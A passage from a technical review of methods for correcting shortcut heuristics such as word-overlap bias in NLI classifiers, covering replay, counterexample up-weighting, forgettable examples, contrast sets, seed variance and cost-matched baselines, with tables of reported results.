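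Replaying original pairs prevented 4.3 of the 5.3 points of loss on SNLI without hurting performance on the revised pairs. The experiment has no run with a fixed sample of original pairs, so it doesn't show whether redrawing the sample matters. Label imbalance may also explain part of the forgetting. The pipeline never produces neutral revisions, so only a sixth of the combined seeds and revisions are neutral, compared with a third of SNLI. Adding original pairs raises the neutral share to a quarter.

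The evidence comes from one small model, and the paper does not report how much the results varied between runs. The same pipeline produced both the training and test revisions. The paper is a single-author preprint that lists no conference or journal, and there is no sign that it has been peer reviewed.

Replay also works when the new data comes from a quite different task. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned only on mathematics scored 16.5% on NLI, while one fine-tuned on equal amounts of mathematics and NLI scored 86.2%. Both scored 12.0% on mathematics. Even a small share of NLI examples kept most of the benefit. Counterexamples are a harder case because they contradict a rule that the model uses on ordinary pairs, whereas nothing in the mathematics contradicts what the model learned about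 NLI. Developers of large language models still use replay. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes mixing in both the base model's own training data and new text that the unmodified model generates.

To choose which original examples to replay, Bai and Hsieh (2024), in *An Efficient Rehearsal Scheme for Catastrophic Forgetting Mitigation during Multi-stage Fine-tuning*, prioritize those that the model got right before further training and gets wrong afterward, so that the limited training goes toward what the model has forgotten.

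Continued training without replay doesn't always cause forgetting, though. *VAULT* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write hypotheses that an SNLI-trained RoBERTa misclassified, and kept those whose labels three other models confirmed. In the best version, training on these pairs alone raised accuracy on SNLI from 88.5% to 90.5%, and adding original SNLI pairs raised it to as much as 92.6%. One plausible reason accuracy didn't fall is that the new pairs used SNLI premises and were written for all three labels. The paper recommends mixing new and original pairs at a ratio of one to four, but it contradicts itself about which is the larger part, so the recommendation isn't usable.

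### Repeating the counterexamples

A trainer can also mix in the counterexamples but show them more often than the other data. Suppose 400 of 400,000 training examples are counterexamples, and the trainer uses batches of 32, so one pass has 12,500 batches. With ordinary shuffling, the model sees each counterexample once per pass, and only about one batch in 32 contains any. If the trainer instead puts one counterexample in every batch, the model sees each one 12,500 / 400 ≈ 31 times per pass, and counterexamples rise from 0.1% to 3.1% of what it sees. Multiplying the loss on each counterexample by about 32 would have a similar average effect, but the counterexamples would influence fewer updates, each more strongly.

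Repeating the counterexamples this often risks overfitting. After 94 repetitions, a network can get the 400 examples right by memorising them or by learning an accidental wording pattern they share. A single wrong label also counts 31 times per pass. The warning sign is near-perfect accuracy on the training counterexamples while accuracy on held-back ones has stopped rising. Stopping when accuracy on the original development set levels off, as Liu and colleagues did, won't detect this, so the trainer needs to hold back some counterexamples too.

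Repetition can also reverse the heuristic. Suppose the 400 counterexamples added to MNLI's roughly 400,000 training pairs are non-entailed pairs with full word overlap. Showing them once per pass raises the non-entailed share of full-overlap pairs from 11% to 23%. Showing them 31 times raises it to about 86%, so the model can label most of these pairs correctly by always predicting non-entailment. About five repetitions would balance the two labels. With more repetitions, entailed pairs with full overlap would need repeating too, to keep that balance.

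Heavy repetition may not be necessary. Training on each of Min's 405 inversions just three times was enough for BERT to classify every subject/object swap in HANS correctly. Gentler forms of up-weighting need no new examples. *How to Improve the Robustness of Closed-Source Models on NLI* (Stacey, 2025) reports gains of up to 1.5% on difficult out-of-domain data from repeating the harder training examples, for models that users can fine-tune only through a provider's service.

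### Finding counterexamples that the data already contains

Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, looked for counterexamples without first naming the heuristic. They trained a weak model for five passes and recorded after each pass which training examples it got right. An example is "forgettable" if the model gets it right and later gets it wrong, or never gets it right. A weak model relies heavily on simple cues, so its forgettable examples should include many on which those cues fail.

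For MNLI, the weak model represented each sentence as a bag of words. Training it on MNLI produced 63,390 forgettable examples, about 16% of the training set. Entailed pairs share more words than other pairs in MNLI as a whole, but they shared fewer among the forgettable examples. Words such as "not" and "never" were also no longer associated with contradiction in these examples.

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for three passes on all of MNLI, then for three more on the forgettable examples alone at a fifth of the learning rate.

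| Second stage | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | 62.9 |
| 63,390 random examples | 84.3 | 63.6 |
| 63,390 forgettable examples | 83.1 | 70.5 |
| 17,748 examples that BERT itself forgot | 83.0 | 68.9 |

The random examples rule out extra training as the explanation. On question pairs, the same method raised accuracy on PAWS from 34.5% to 48.8% and lowered it on QQP from 90.9% to 89.0%.

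The first stage is essential. BERT fine-tuned only on the 63,390 forgettable examples scored 68.2% on MNLI, compared with 79.9% when fine-tuned on the same number of random examples. When fine-tuned only on the examples that BERT itself forgot, it scored 49.6% on MNLI and 37.9% on HANS, the latter well below chance. Hard examples seem to help correct a model already trained on the task but to work poorly as its only training data.

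The drop in MNLI accuracy was mostly on entailed pairs. Accuracy on those with above-average word overlap fell from 89.9% to 85.1%, while accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose slightly. Some of the gain on HANS also looks like a change of threshold. Before the second stage, BERT could already separate entailed from non-entailed HANS pairs, but only with a very high probability cut-off for answering "entailment". Afterwards, the usual cut-off of 0.5 worked best. Accuracy alone couldn't rule out such a change in Min's experiment.

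The method also needs prior knowledge of the heuristic, because the choice of weak model largely determines which heuristic the second stage corrects. The bag-of-words examples did not help on the NLI stress tests or on the hard part of MNLI, where hypothesis-only cues fail. Accuracy on the hard part improved, from 76.5% to 78.0%, only when Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues used a weak model that read just the hypothesis.

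### Using each pair as a pair

Ordinary training shuffles the data, so a seed example and its revision usually land in different batches, and the model gets no signal that they are related. *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel, 2020) adds a loss term that uses this pairing.

Suppose x₀ and x₁ are the vectors for the negative and positive versions of a review, and g is the gradient of the model's positive score at x₀, the direction in which a small change to the input raises that score fastest. The extra term is

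1 − g·(x₁ − x₀) / (‖g‖ ‖x₁ − x₀‖)

The extra loss term is zero when the gradient points exactly from the negative version to the positive one. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus λ times this term, which requires two more backward passes through the network for each batch.

In a simplified example, two numbers describe each review, one for genre and one for opinion. A positive romance is (1, 1) and its negative revision is (1, −1), so the difference is (0, 2). A linear classifier with weights (3, 4) scores them 7 and −1, so it labels both correctly although it still relies on genre. Its gradient is (3, 4), which gives a penalty of 0.2. Only a classifier with no weight on genre and a positive weight on opinion has zero penalty.

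Teney and colleagues tested this on Kaushik's reviews. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Original | Revised | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 82.6 | 55.3 | 78.6 | 61.0 | 82.8 |
| Originals and revisions | 82.0 | 88.7 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 87.4 |
| The same, with the gradient term | 83.8 | 91.2 | 81.6 | 65.4 | 88.8 |

With randomly matched pairs instead of real ones, accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50%, so the pairing carries real information.

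The NLI results are much weaker. Adding revisions lowered accuracy on original SNLI pairs from 42.0% to 39.1%, and the gradient term raised it to 44.4%. These scores are not far above chance (33%), and random pairs also did slightly better than plain mixing. The models were tiny and averaged each sentence's word vectors. Swapping a subject and an object therefore leaves the input unchanged, so x₁ − x₀ is zero and the method cannot help with word order. Teney and colleagues left larger pretrained models to future work.

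### Selecting the most useful counterexamples

Someone with more counterexamples than they want to use can choose which to keep by looking at how the model behaves on them during training. Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, tried this on Adversarial SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set with distractor sentences. They trained ELECTRA-Small on the challenge set for five passes and, after each pass, scored its answer to each question against the correct one. They then trained the original model for one pass on the questions whose scores had varied most, which they call the most ambiguous. The table gives F1 scores, which measure the overlap between predicted and correct answers. In the shuffled version, the distractor no longer always comes last.

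| Inoculation set | SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD | Shuffled version | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 71.0 | 69.1 | 49.8 |
| 700 random examples | 84.2 | 81.3 | 73.9 | 48.0 |
| 700 with distractors | 83.3 | 82.1 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
| 500 most ambiguous | 83.6 | 83.4 | 76.0 | 46.9 |

The ambiguous examples gave the best challenge scores with the smallest set. Chen and Tanrikulu also claim that these examples reduced performance less on other datasets, but random selection did better on both SQuAD and TriviaQA.

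A more serious problem is that the paper doesn't mention removing the 500 training examples from the 1,787-example challenge set before testing. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 63.6% to 76.9%, or by about 237 answers. If the training examples were still in the test, memorising fewer than half of them could account for the whole gain. Selecting by ambiguity would make this worse, since it favours questions that the model gets wrong at first and can learn within a few passes. Testing on the shuffled version doesn't rule out memorisation, because it contains the same questions and answers. Until someone repeats the comparison on separate test examples, random selection is the safer default.

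## Checking that one heuristic has not replaced another

A model trained on non-entailed pairs with full overlap may reverse the overlap heuristic and predict "non-entailment" whenever overlap is high. It would still score perfectly on the cases the repair targeted.

The table uses invented counts to illustrate the problem. The test has 2,000 pairs with full overlap. The heuristic is right on the 1,000 supporting cases, which are all entailed, and wrong on the 1,000 contradicting cases.

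| What the model does | Supporting cases right | Contradicting cases right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "entailment" every time (old heuristic) | 1,000 | 0 | 50% |
| Answers "non-entailment" every time (reversed heuristic) | 0 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Answers "non-entailment" to a random 70% | 300 | 700 | 50% |
| Mostly understands the sentences | 950 | 950 | 95% |

If only the contradicting cases are scored, a model using the reversed heuristic does better than a model that can actually do the task. The result in the third row is more likely to mislead in practice, because a rise from 0 to 700 looks like partial learning.

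A model that responds only to overlap answers "entailment" equally often on both halves. If that share is *e*, its accuracy is *e* on the supporting cases and 1 − *e* on the contradicting ones, so the average is always 50%. A simple measure of what the model can tell apart, in percentage points, is therefore

separation = accuracy on supporting cases + accuracy on contradicting cases − 100

The first three models have a separation of 0 and the last has 90.

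### Report both halves of the test

*Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022) reports results on both halves of HANS for three debiasing methods, which try to reduce a model's use of shortcuts without adding examples. Two of them were described earlier, training for 20 passes and adding a second stage of training on forgettable examples. The third, product of experts, trains the main model together with a weak one and computes the loss on their combined prediction, softmax(log p_weak + log p_main). When the weak model is confidently right about an example, the loss is small and the main model learns little from that example.

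The table gives average accuracy over three seeds, in per cent. The separation column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Training | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed | Separation | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 98.5 | 29.3 | 27.8 | 84.2 |
| BERT | 20 passes | 99.0 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 83.4 |
| BERT | Forgettable examples | 91.8 | 55.9 | 47.7 | 82.7 |
| BERT | Product of experts | 71.6 | 62.2 | 33.8 | 80.0 |
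| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 98.5 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 87.2 |
| RoBERTa | Forgettable examples | 88.1 | 69.7 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| RoBERTa | Product of experts | 79.3 | 71.4 | 50.7 | 84.6 |

Product of experts looks best for both models if we look only at the non-entailed column. For BERT, it gained 33 points there but lost 27 on the entailed half, so most of the apparent improvement came from predicting "non-entailment" more often. Training on the forgettable examples gained less on the non-entailed half but improved separation by 20 points.

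Separation can also rise just because the cut-off for answering "entailment" has changed. It is therefore worth also reporting the chance that a random entailed pair gets a higher entailment probability than a random non-entailed pair, since this doesn't depend on the cut-off.

Higher accuracy on cases that contradict the heuristic doesn't show that the counterexamples caused the improvement. Rajaee and colleagues removed the 782 non-entailed pairs with full overlap from the forgettable set and repeated BERT's second stage. Accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS still reached 50.3%, so about four fifths of the gain remained. BERT had already seen those pairs in the first stage, however, so this doesn't show that it could have made the same gain without ever seeing them. A repair experiment needs a similar control, in which the model gets the same extra training without the counterexamples.

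Few-shot training can raise accuracy on the entailed half of HANS while lowering it on the other half. Using a yes/maybe/no prompt like Utama's, Rajaee and colleagues found that BERT without any NLI training got 57.5% of the entailed pairs right and 53.1% of the others. With 32 training examples per label, the figures were 98.3% and 3.3%. With 64 examples per label, balancing the training examples across four levels of word overlap changed the result from 99.4% and 1.1% to 69.8% and 35.1%. Balancing made the bias towards entailment much weaker but did not make BERT much better at the task. It predicted entailment only 5 points more often for entailed pairs than for the others, compared with 11 points before any training.

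### Hold out whole constructions

A model can score high on both halves by using a new heuristic if each half contains only constructions it saw in training. For example, it may have learned to treat the passive as a sign of one label. BERT seems to have done this when McCoy and colleagues left one kind of passive out of its added training data.

The choice of constructions to hold out depends on which substitute heuristic the model is most likely to learn. After training on inversions, the most likely one is that rearranged words mean non-entailment. This rule gives the right label in two of the four rows below and the wrong label in the other two, so a useful held-out test needs all four. The last column gives the range of accuracy, in per cent, over the hundred ordinary BERT runs by McCoy and colleagues.

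| Order of the words | Correct label | Example | Range without repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Non-entailment | "The senators mentioned the artist." / "The artist mentioned the senators." | 0–66 |
| Changed | Entailment | "The authors were supported by the tourists." / "The tourists supported the authors." | 99–100 |
| Kept | Non-entailment | "The managers near the scientist shouted." / "The scientist shouted." | 0–35 |
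| Kept | Entailment | "The tourists by the actor called the authors." / "The tourists called the authors." | 98–100 |

The entailed rows are especially useful because their accuracy varies little between ordinary runs. Min and colleagues found that inversions lowered average accuracy on entailed passives to 67%, and chance variation between ordinary runs could not explain that drop. On the subject/object swaps, however, a rise from 19% to 50% in a single run would be well within the ordinary range.

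### Test cases that lack the shortcut feature

Every pair in HANS has full word overlap, so HANS can't show how a repair affects pairs with less overlap. This matters because Jha and colleagues had found, in simulated data, that a few counterexamples made models replace one rule about the shortcut with another before they used the intended feature.

Rajaee and colleagues tested models across the whole range of overlap, defined as the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. They trained the models on MNLI and sorted all of SNLI into seven bins by overlap. At the low end are pairs with no shared words, such as the entailment from "A couple sits in the grass" to "People are outside". The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent, with separation calculated as before.

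| Overlap | Entailed | Non-entailed | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.7 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 | 75.9 |
| 60% to under 80% | 85.2 | 86.2 | 71.4 |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 | 66.1 |
| 20% to under 40% | 64.5 | 95.1 | 59.6 |
| Above 0% and under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 | 52.2 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 | 56.8 |

The familiar bias towards entailment is severe only when overlap is complete, and most of it disappears when a single word changes. As overlap falls, a bias towards non-entailment grows, which Rajaee and colleagues call the reverse bias. BERT misses almost half of the entailed pairs that share few words. RoBERTa has a milder form of the bias, with 68.6% accuracy on the entailed pairs in the second-lowest overlap bin and 96.0% on the non-entailed pairs.

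All three debiasing methods improved accuracy on non-entailed pairs with full overlap, but they left the reverse bias about as strong as before, and testing only on HANS would not have revealed that bias.

It is unclear how much of the reverse bias is a shortcut. Recognising that "youthful human beings" are young people takes more knowledge than matching identical words, and a model that can't connect the two phrases will reasonably predict "non-entailment". SNLI also contains labelling errors, which Rajaee and colleagues expect to matter most in the rarer groups. Measured by separation, BERT does far better on pairs with little overlap than on pairs with full overlap, so the two biases are not equally serious.

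When checking a repair, comparing accuracy before and after matters more than explaining why it changed. Inversions add only non-entailed pairs with full or nearly full overlap, so there is no obvious reason they would help BERT recognise a paraphrase. They might even make it predict "non-entailment" more often on all kinds of pairs. The check requires no new examples, only sorting an existing development set by overlap and label and comparing accuracy in each group.

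### Repeat the training with many seeds

Pairs of the hundred BERT runs agreed on 93.1% of MNLI labels on average. But their accuracy on the HANS cases where the overlap heuristic fails ranged from 5% to 55%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. On one construction, with premises like "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%.

The size of the test set can't explain this spread, because HANS has 5,000 non-entailed overlap pairs, and random sampling of pairs would move a score of 28% by only about 0.6 points. The runs had learned different rules. *BERTs of a feather* suggests that the training loss has many minima that fit MNLI equally well, and that small random differences determine which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work by Juneja and colleagues on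 the same hundred models, which found that the runs that relied on overlap and those that generalised better lay in separate basins of the loss. An average can therefore combine two kinds of model, so a report should also show the individual runs.

The standard deviation helps decide how many runs a comparison needs. If runs vary by 12 points both before and after a repair, the difference between two averages of *n* runs has a standard error of

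12 × √(2/n)

The standard error of the difference between two averages is 17 points with one run on each side, 7.6 with five and 3.8 with twenty. Five runs on each side are more than enough to detect a gain of 45 points like Min's. An 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 10 points at the usual 5% significance level would require about 23 runs on each side. The subsequence cases, where the standard deviation was only 2 points, need far fewer.

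Reporting the best run is worse than reporting a random one. If scores vary roughly normally, the best of five runs is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, which here is a gain of 14 points even if the model has not been repaired.

The run with the best ordinary validation score is unlikely to be the one that best repaired the heuristic, as measured on HANS. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT-base on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores did only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. Validation scores barely predicted results there even though the test set contained the same kind of data, whereas HANS contains a different kind.

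The hundred runs probably understate the variation, because they all started from the same pretrained BERT. McCoy and colleagues expect the results to vary more if the pretraining is also repeated. Retraining with new seeds also doesn't substitute for drawing new counterexamples.

### Look for shortcuts outside the test

All of these checks assume that testers know which shortcuts to look for. *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (Ravichander, Stacey and Rei, 2023) examines what happens when the data also contains a shortcut they don't know about, using six tasks with two planted shortcuts each and debiasing BERT against only the first.

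One task was to tell synonyms from antonyms in sentence pairs like "What the group hate most is the sickness" and "What the group hate most is the illness". For the targeted shortcut, "hate" was changed to "like" in some entailed pairs and to "love" in some non-entailed ones. For the hidden shortcut, an opening phrase about belief was added to each sentence, and the two phrases matched in entailed pairs and differed in non-entailed ones.

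The table shows results for reweighting, which gives less weight to training examples that the targeted shortcut predicts correctly. Reliance is the percentage of predictions that agree with a shortcut, so 50 means the shortcut has no influence. The clean test contains neither shortcut. All figures are averages over five seeds.

| Task | Reliance on targeted shortcut | Reliance on hidden shortcut | Accuracy on clean test |
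|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers | 98.6 → 50.1 | 53.4 → 59.0 | 94.5 → 94.0 |
| Compare two sums | 97.8 → 49.9 | 60.6 → 90.4 | 83.0 → 80.1 |
| Check divisibility of sums | 97.9 → 50.1 | 68.7 → 99.5 | 49.9 → 49.9 |
| Synonym or antonym | 90.2 → 48.6 | 75.0 → 99.9 | 67.6 → 67.1 |
| Logic with "and" and "or" | 84.7 → 49.2 | 63.7 → 90.4 | 100.0 → 99.7 |
| Common-sense pronouns | 92.4 → 47.4 | 72.7 → 100.0 | 50.2 → 51.1 |

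In every task, the targeted shortcut lost its influence and the hidden one gained influence, while accuracy on the clean test hardly improved. Measuring only the targeted shortcut would have made all six repairs look successful.

Reweighting and product of experts consistently increased reliance on the hidden shortcut. Ravichander and colleagues say this of debiasing in general, but it doesn't hold for their third method, confidence regularisation, which makes the model less certain on examples where the targeted shortcut works. That method lowered reliance on the hidden shortcut in three of the six tasks, but didn't improve accuracy on the clean test in any of them.

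When the targeted shortcut was the only one in the data, reweighting to remove it raised accuracy on comparing two numbers from 86.7% to 95.5%, but accuracy on the divisibility and pronoun tasks stayed near chance. Removing shortcuts leaves a model near chance if it can't learn the intended feature.

These experiments changed the loss rather than adding counterexamples, and their shortcuts were artificial and unusually strong. Augmentation could still have the same effect, because counterexamples to one heuristic leave every other cue in the data as useful as before. It is sensible to test for all the known heuristics, including negation words and hypothesis-only cues, before and after a repair, because training on revised examples can strengthen biases that the revisions were not meant to change.

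Looking inside the model may reveal some of what behavioural tests miss. In *Identifying and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Natural Language Understanding*, Sae Lim, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2024) replaced the activity of single neurons in BERT with their average activity on pairs with very high overlap, and measured how the output changed. The effects of the bias remained concentrated in particular parts of the network even after other debiasing methods were applied.

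### Contrast sets and consistency

Expert edits can expose a shortcut that nobody has identified. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the people who build a dataset make small changes to some of its test examples, usually changing the correct label. The edited versions of one example form a contrast set. Contrast sets resemble Kaushik's revised data, but experts write them and they are used only for testing. The experts work without seeing a model's answers so that their edits don't target one model's quirks.

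A model is consistent on a group if it gets the original and every edited version right. Suppose the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor", and the two hypotheses are "The actor paid the doctor" and "The doctor paid the actor". The overlap heuristic and its reversal each give both hypotheses the same label, so each gets one pair right, for 50% accuracy and 0% consistency. As with Kaushik's revisions, the same is true of any rule that uses only the unedited text, which here is the premise.

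Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, several of them for classification but none for NLI. The table shows six of the ten. Scores are accuracies in per cent, except for the number questions (F1) and parsing (the share of correct attachments).

| Task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Whether a statement supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
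| Yes/no questions about a paragraph | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Whether a sentence is true of two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Questions about numbers in a paragraph | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Attaching a phrase when parsing a sentence | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

In the parsing test, the last phrase of "They demanded talks with local US commanders" belongs to "talks", while the last phrase of "They demanded talks with great urgency" belongs to "demanded". The parser's consistency, the rate at which it got both versions right, was only 17.3%. This suggests that it usually attached the phrase based on the words before it and ignored the phrase itself. Its separate scores of 64.7% and 46.0% don't show this and could be mistaken for moderate skill.

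The edited examples were not simply harder than the originals. Gardner and colleagues tested people who hadn't written the edits. These people scored only 0.4 points lower on the edited film reviews and 1.2 lower on the edited claims, though 6.8 lower on one of the two reading tasks.

Consistency scores from different datasets are hard to compare, because a larger group of edits gives the model more chances to fail. Each film review has one edited version, while each yes/no question has almost five on average. A high score also doesn't prove competence, since a few edits can't cover every way an example might change. The test is also less informative for a model trained on similar edits, because the model may have learned the editors' habits.

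Most of the datasets took one to three minutes per edited example, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand. Film reviews took longer, with three people spending about 70 hours writing and checking 588 of them, or roughly seven minutes each. Parsing took about 15 minutes per sentence. At the usual rate, an expert would need three to ten hours to make a set of 200 edits to short NLI pairs.

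## Measuring whether the gain reaches other data

Held-out constructions and contrast sets stay close to the data that researchers set out to repair. A classifier may also have to work on out-of-domain data, text for the same task from a source it never trained on. In early work, Min's inversions helped BERT on constructions they didn't contain, and Kaushik and colleagues found that training on revised film reviews raised accuracy on product reviews and Twitter posts. Later studies compared this kind of training data with ordinary new examples, and for NLI the ordinary examples usually helped as much.

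### Choosing a baseline

Suppose researchers start with 1,700 seed examples, pay for 6,600 revisions, and find that a model trained on all 8,300 examples beats one trained on the seeds alone. The gain may come from the amount of data, since almost five times as much data of any kind would probably help. A fairer comparison is with a model trained on 8,300 ordinary examples, or on as many ordinary examples as the same money would buy.

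If a revision costs a fraction *r* of the price of an ordinary example, the budget for 6,600 revisions buys 6,600*r* ordinary examples. At *r* = 1, matching the datasets by cost is the same as matching them by number of examples. At *r* = 1/3, the comparison dataset has only 1,700 + 2,200 = 3,900 examples, which makes it much easier to beat.

The choice of baseline matters most when revisions make up a large part of the training data, as in most of the studies below. It matters less with a few hundred targeted counterexamples. Adding 405 ordinary pairs to MNLI would change almost nothing, so a clear gain from adding 405 inversions must come from their content.

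### Equal cost on yes/no questions

In *More Bang for Your Buck*, Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) made cost the main variable. They used BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions that a model answers from a paragraph. Crowdworkers edited existing questions to reverse the answer, adding or removing up to four terms. They kept trying until a RoBERTa model trained on BoolQ had low confidence in its answer. Other workers then answered the edited questions, and the researchers dropped any without a clear majority answer. This gave 17,323 questions in 4,064 clusters, each containing a seed question and its edits.

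If an ordinary question costs 1 unit, a cluster of *c* questions costs 1 + (*c* − 1)*r*, and a budget *b* buys

C = b / (1 + (c − 1)r)

clusters. With a budget of 1,500 and four questions per cluster, cheaper edits buy more data:

| Cost of an edit, *r* | Cost of a cluster | Clusters | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 375 | 1,500 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | About 536 | About 2,140 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 750 | 3,000 |

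The comparison dataset always had 1,500 questions, one from each cluster. Khashabi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on five random draws of each kind of dataset. They tested it on BoolQ, on 339 expert edits of BoolQ questions from Gardner's contrast sets, and on 260 yes/no questions from MultiRC, a different reading-comprehension dataset.

In a separate run with a fixed total of 3,700 questions (*r* = 1), larger clusters made no difference on two of the three tests, so an edited question was worth about as much as a new one. Edits gave better results when they cost at most 60% as much as new questions. The size of the advantage at that price is unclear, because the paper's introduction gives 9% on the expert edits and 4.5% on MultiRC, while a figure caption gives 3–5%.

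Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question. They didn't know what BoolQ's original questions had cost and assumed $0.60, which makes *r* a third. With that ratio, they estimated an advantage of about 10% on the expert edits and 5% on MultiRC. The estimate depends on the assumed price. It also doesn't account for the fact that workers could test each edited question against a model to find difficult ones, which the writers of ordinary questions couldn't do.

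The paper also reports accuracy, in per cent, for models trained on the complete datasets.

| Training data | BoolQ | Crowdworkers' edits | Experts' edits | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 86.1 | 68.7 | 71.1 | 70.3 |
| Seeds and edits | 78.6 | 78.4 | 69.3 | 76.5 |
| Both | 85.5 | 81.1 | 76.4 | 78.8 |

The first two training sets are nearly the same size, at about 9,400 and 9,700 questions. Models trained on the edited set scored much higher on edits by the same crowdworkers, slightly lower on edits by experts, and higher on MultiRC. But the last two tests are small, so the 6.2-point difference on MultiRC is about 16 questions, and the 1.8-point difference on the expert edits is about six. Models trained on the combined set scored highest on three of the four tests, but that set was also twice as large.

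### Equal numbers on NLI

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, ran the equal-number comparison for NLI. They trained RoBERTa-base on three datasets:

- the 8,300 seeds and revisions that Kaushik's editors had produced from SNLI
- 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, drawn at random five times
- the 1,700 seeds alone

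Each round of training had 20 runs, with randomly chosen learning rates, batch sizes and seeds. The out-of-domain test was MNLI's validation data.

Training on the revised data worked better than training on the seeds alone, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary pairs. Results were similar on most of the diagnostic sets that Huang and colleagues tried. The exception was the negation stress test, where the model trained on the seeds plus 6,600 revisions did worse than the models trained on the seeds alone or on ordinary pairs. HANS wasn't useful for comparing the datasets, because accuracy on its adversarial examples stayed below 3%.

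One explanation is that revisions repeat most of the seed's wording. Huang and colleagues counted the distinct word sequences in each dataset.

| Words in sequence | 8,300 ordinary pairs | 8,300 seeds and revisions | 1,700 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,200 | 4,800 | 3,500 |
| 2 | 30,400 | 21,600 | 13,000 |
| 3 | 52,300 | 36,300 | 19,900 |
| 4 | 60,200 | 42,500 | 21,500 |

The 6,600 revisions added 21,000 new four-word sequences, or about 3.2 per revision. Going from 1,700 to 8,300 ordinary pairs adds roughly 38,700, or about 5.9 per added pair. If varied wording helps on MNLI, a revision has to make up for supplying about half as much of it as an ordinary pair. The counts fit the results but don't prove that variety caused them.

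Huang and colleagues also cite a study from the same year by Bowman and others, which suggests that workers take about as long to edit an NLI example as to write one. In that case *r* is close to 1, and revising saves no time either.

### The causal argument for revising

There is still a good theoretical reason to expect revisions to help. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) explains it with a small linear model. In the model, an intended feature x₁ causes the label, while a shortcut feature x₂ has no effect on it. The two features are correlated because they share a common cause, much as a film's genre might be correlated with its quality.

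If a regression sees x₁ exactly, it gives x₂ no weight, since x₂ adds no information. If it sees x₁ with some noise, x₂ becomes useful as a second clue to the true value of x₁. Suppose that the common cause and the random part of each feature all have variance 1, and that every causal effect has size 1. With noise of variance *s* on x₁, the fitted weights are

weight on x₁ = 3 / (3 + 2s), weight on x₂ = s / (3 + 2s)

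With no noise, the weights on x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0. At *s* = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2, and at *s* = 3 the regression relies equally on both features. As the noise grows without limit, the weights approach 0 and 0.5.

Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network which has learned an imperfect representation from limited data is in a similar position, even though text isn't noisy in this literal sense. Once revisions have removed the correlation between x₂ and the label, x₂ no longer helps predict it, however poorly the model represents x₁.

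If this account is right, replacing the edited words in the training data with random words should push a model towards shortcuts and hurt it most on outside data. Replacing the unedited words should do less harm there, or even help. Kaushik and colleagues tried both. For NLI, instead of edited words, they used words that people had highlighted as reasons for the label. The figures are changes in accuracy, in points, after replacing all the words of one kind. The outside data are Yelp reviews for sentiment and MNLI for NLI.

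| Model and training data | Edited or highlighted words: same source | Outside data | Remaining words: same source | Outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, film reviews | About −11 | −28.7 | About −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT, film reviews | −18.4 | −31.4 | −16.1 | −13.6 |
| BERT, SNLI | −19.7 | −22.3 | −6.2 | −4.8 |

The sentiment results match the prediction well. The two kinds of noise did similar harm on film reviews, but on Yelp, noise on the edited words did far more harm than the other kind. This pattern didn't appear when the researchers selected the words automatically, using a network's attention weights or gradients.

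The NLI results are weaker evidence. Kaushik and colleagues kept only pairs with at least ten highlighted words, and in many the highlighted words far outnumbered the others, so replacing them destroyed more of the text than replacing the others did. BERT also lost accuracy on outside data when random words replaced the unhighlighted ones, which suggests that some of those were useful too.

The same paper repeats the equal-number comparison for film reviews. The mix of originals and revisions did better with all four classifiers on all three outside datasets. BERT's accuracy, for example, rose from 80.0% to 83.3% on Amazon reviews and from 72.6% to 82.8% on Twitter.

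To test whether the human editors were necessary, Kaushik and colleagues also used four programs that rewrite text with the opposite sentiment. They report that these rewrites often helped, but the rewrites beat the same number of ordinary reviews in only 8 of the 48 reported comparisons and never beat the human revisions. All four programs predate the language models researchers now use for this job.

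### When edits cover only part of the intended feature

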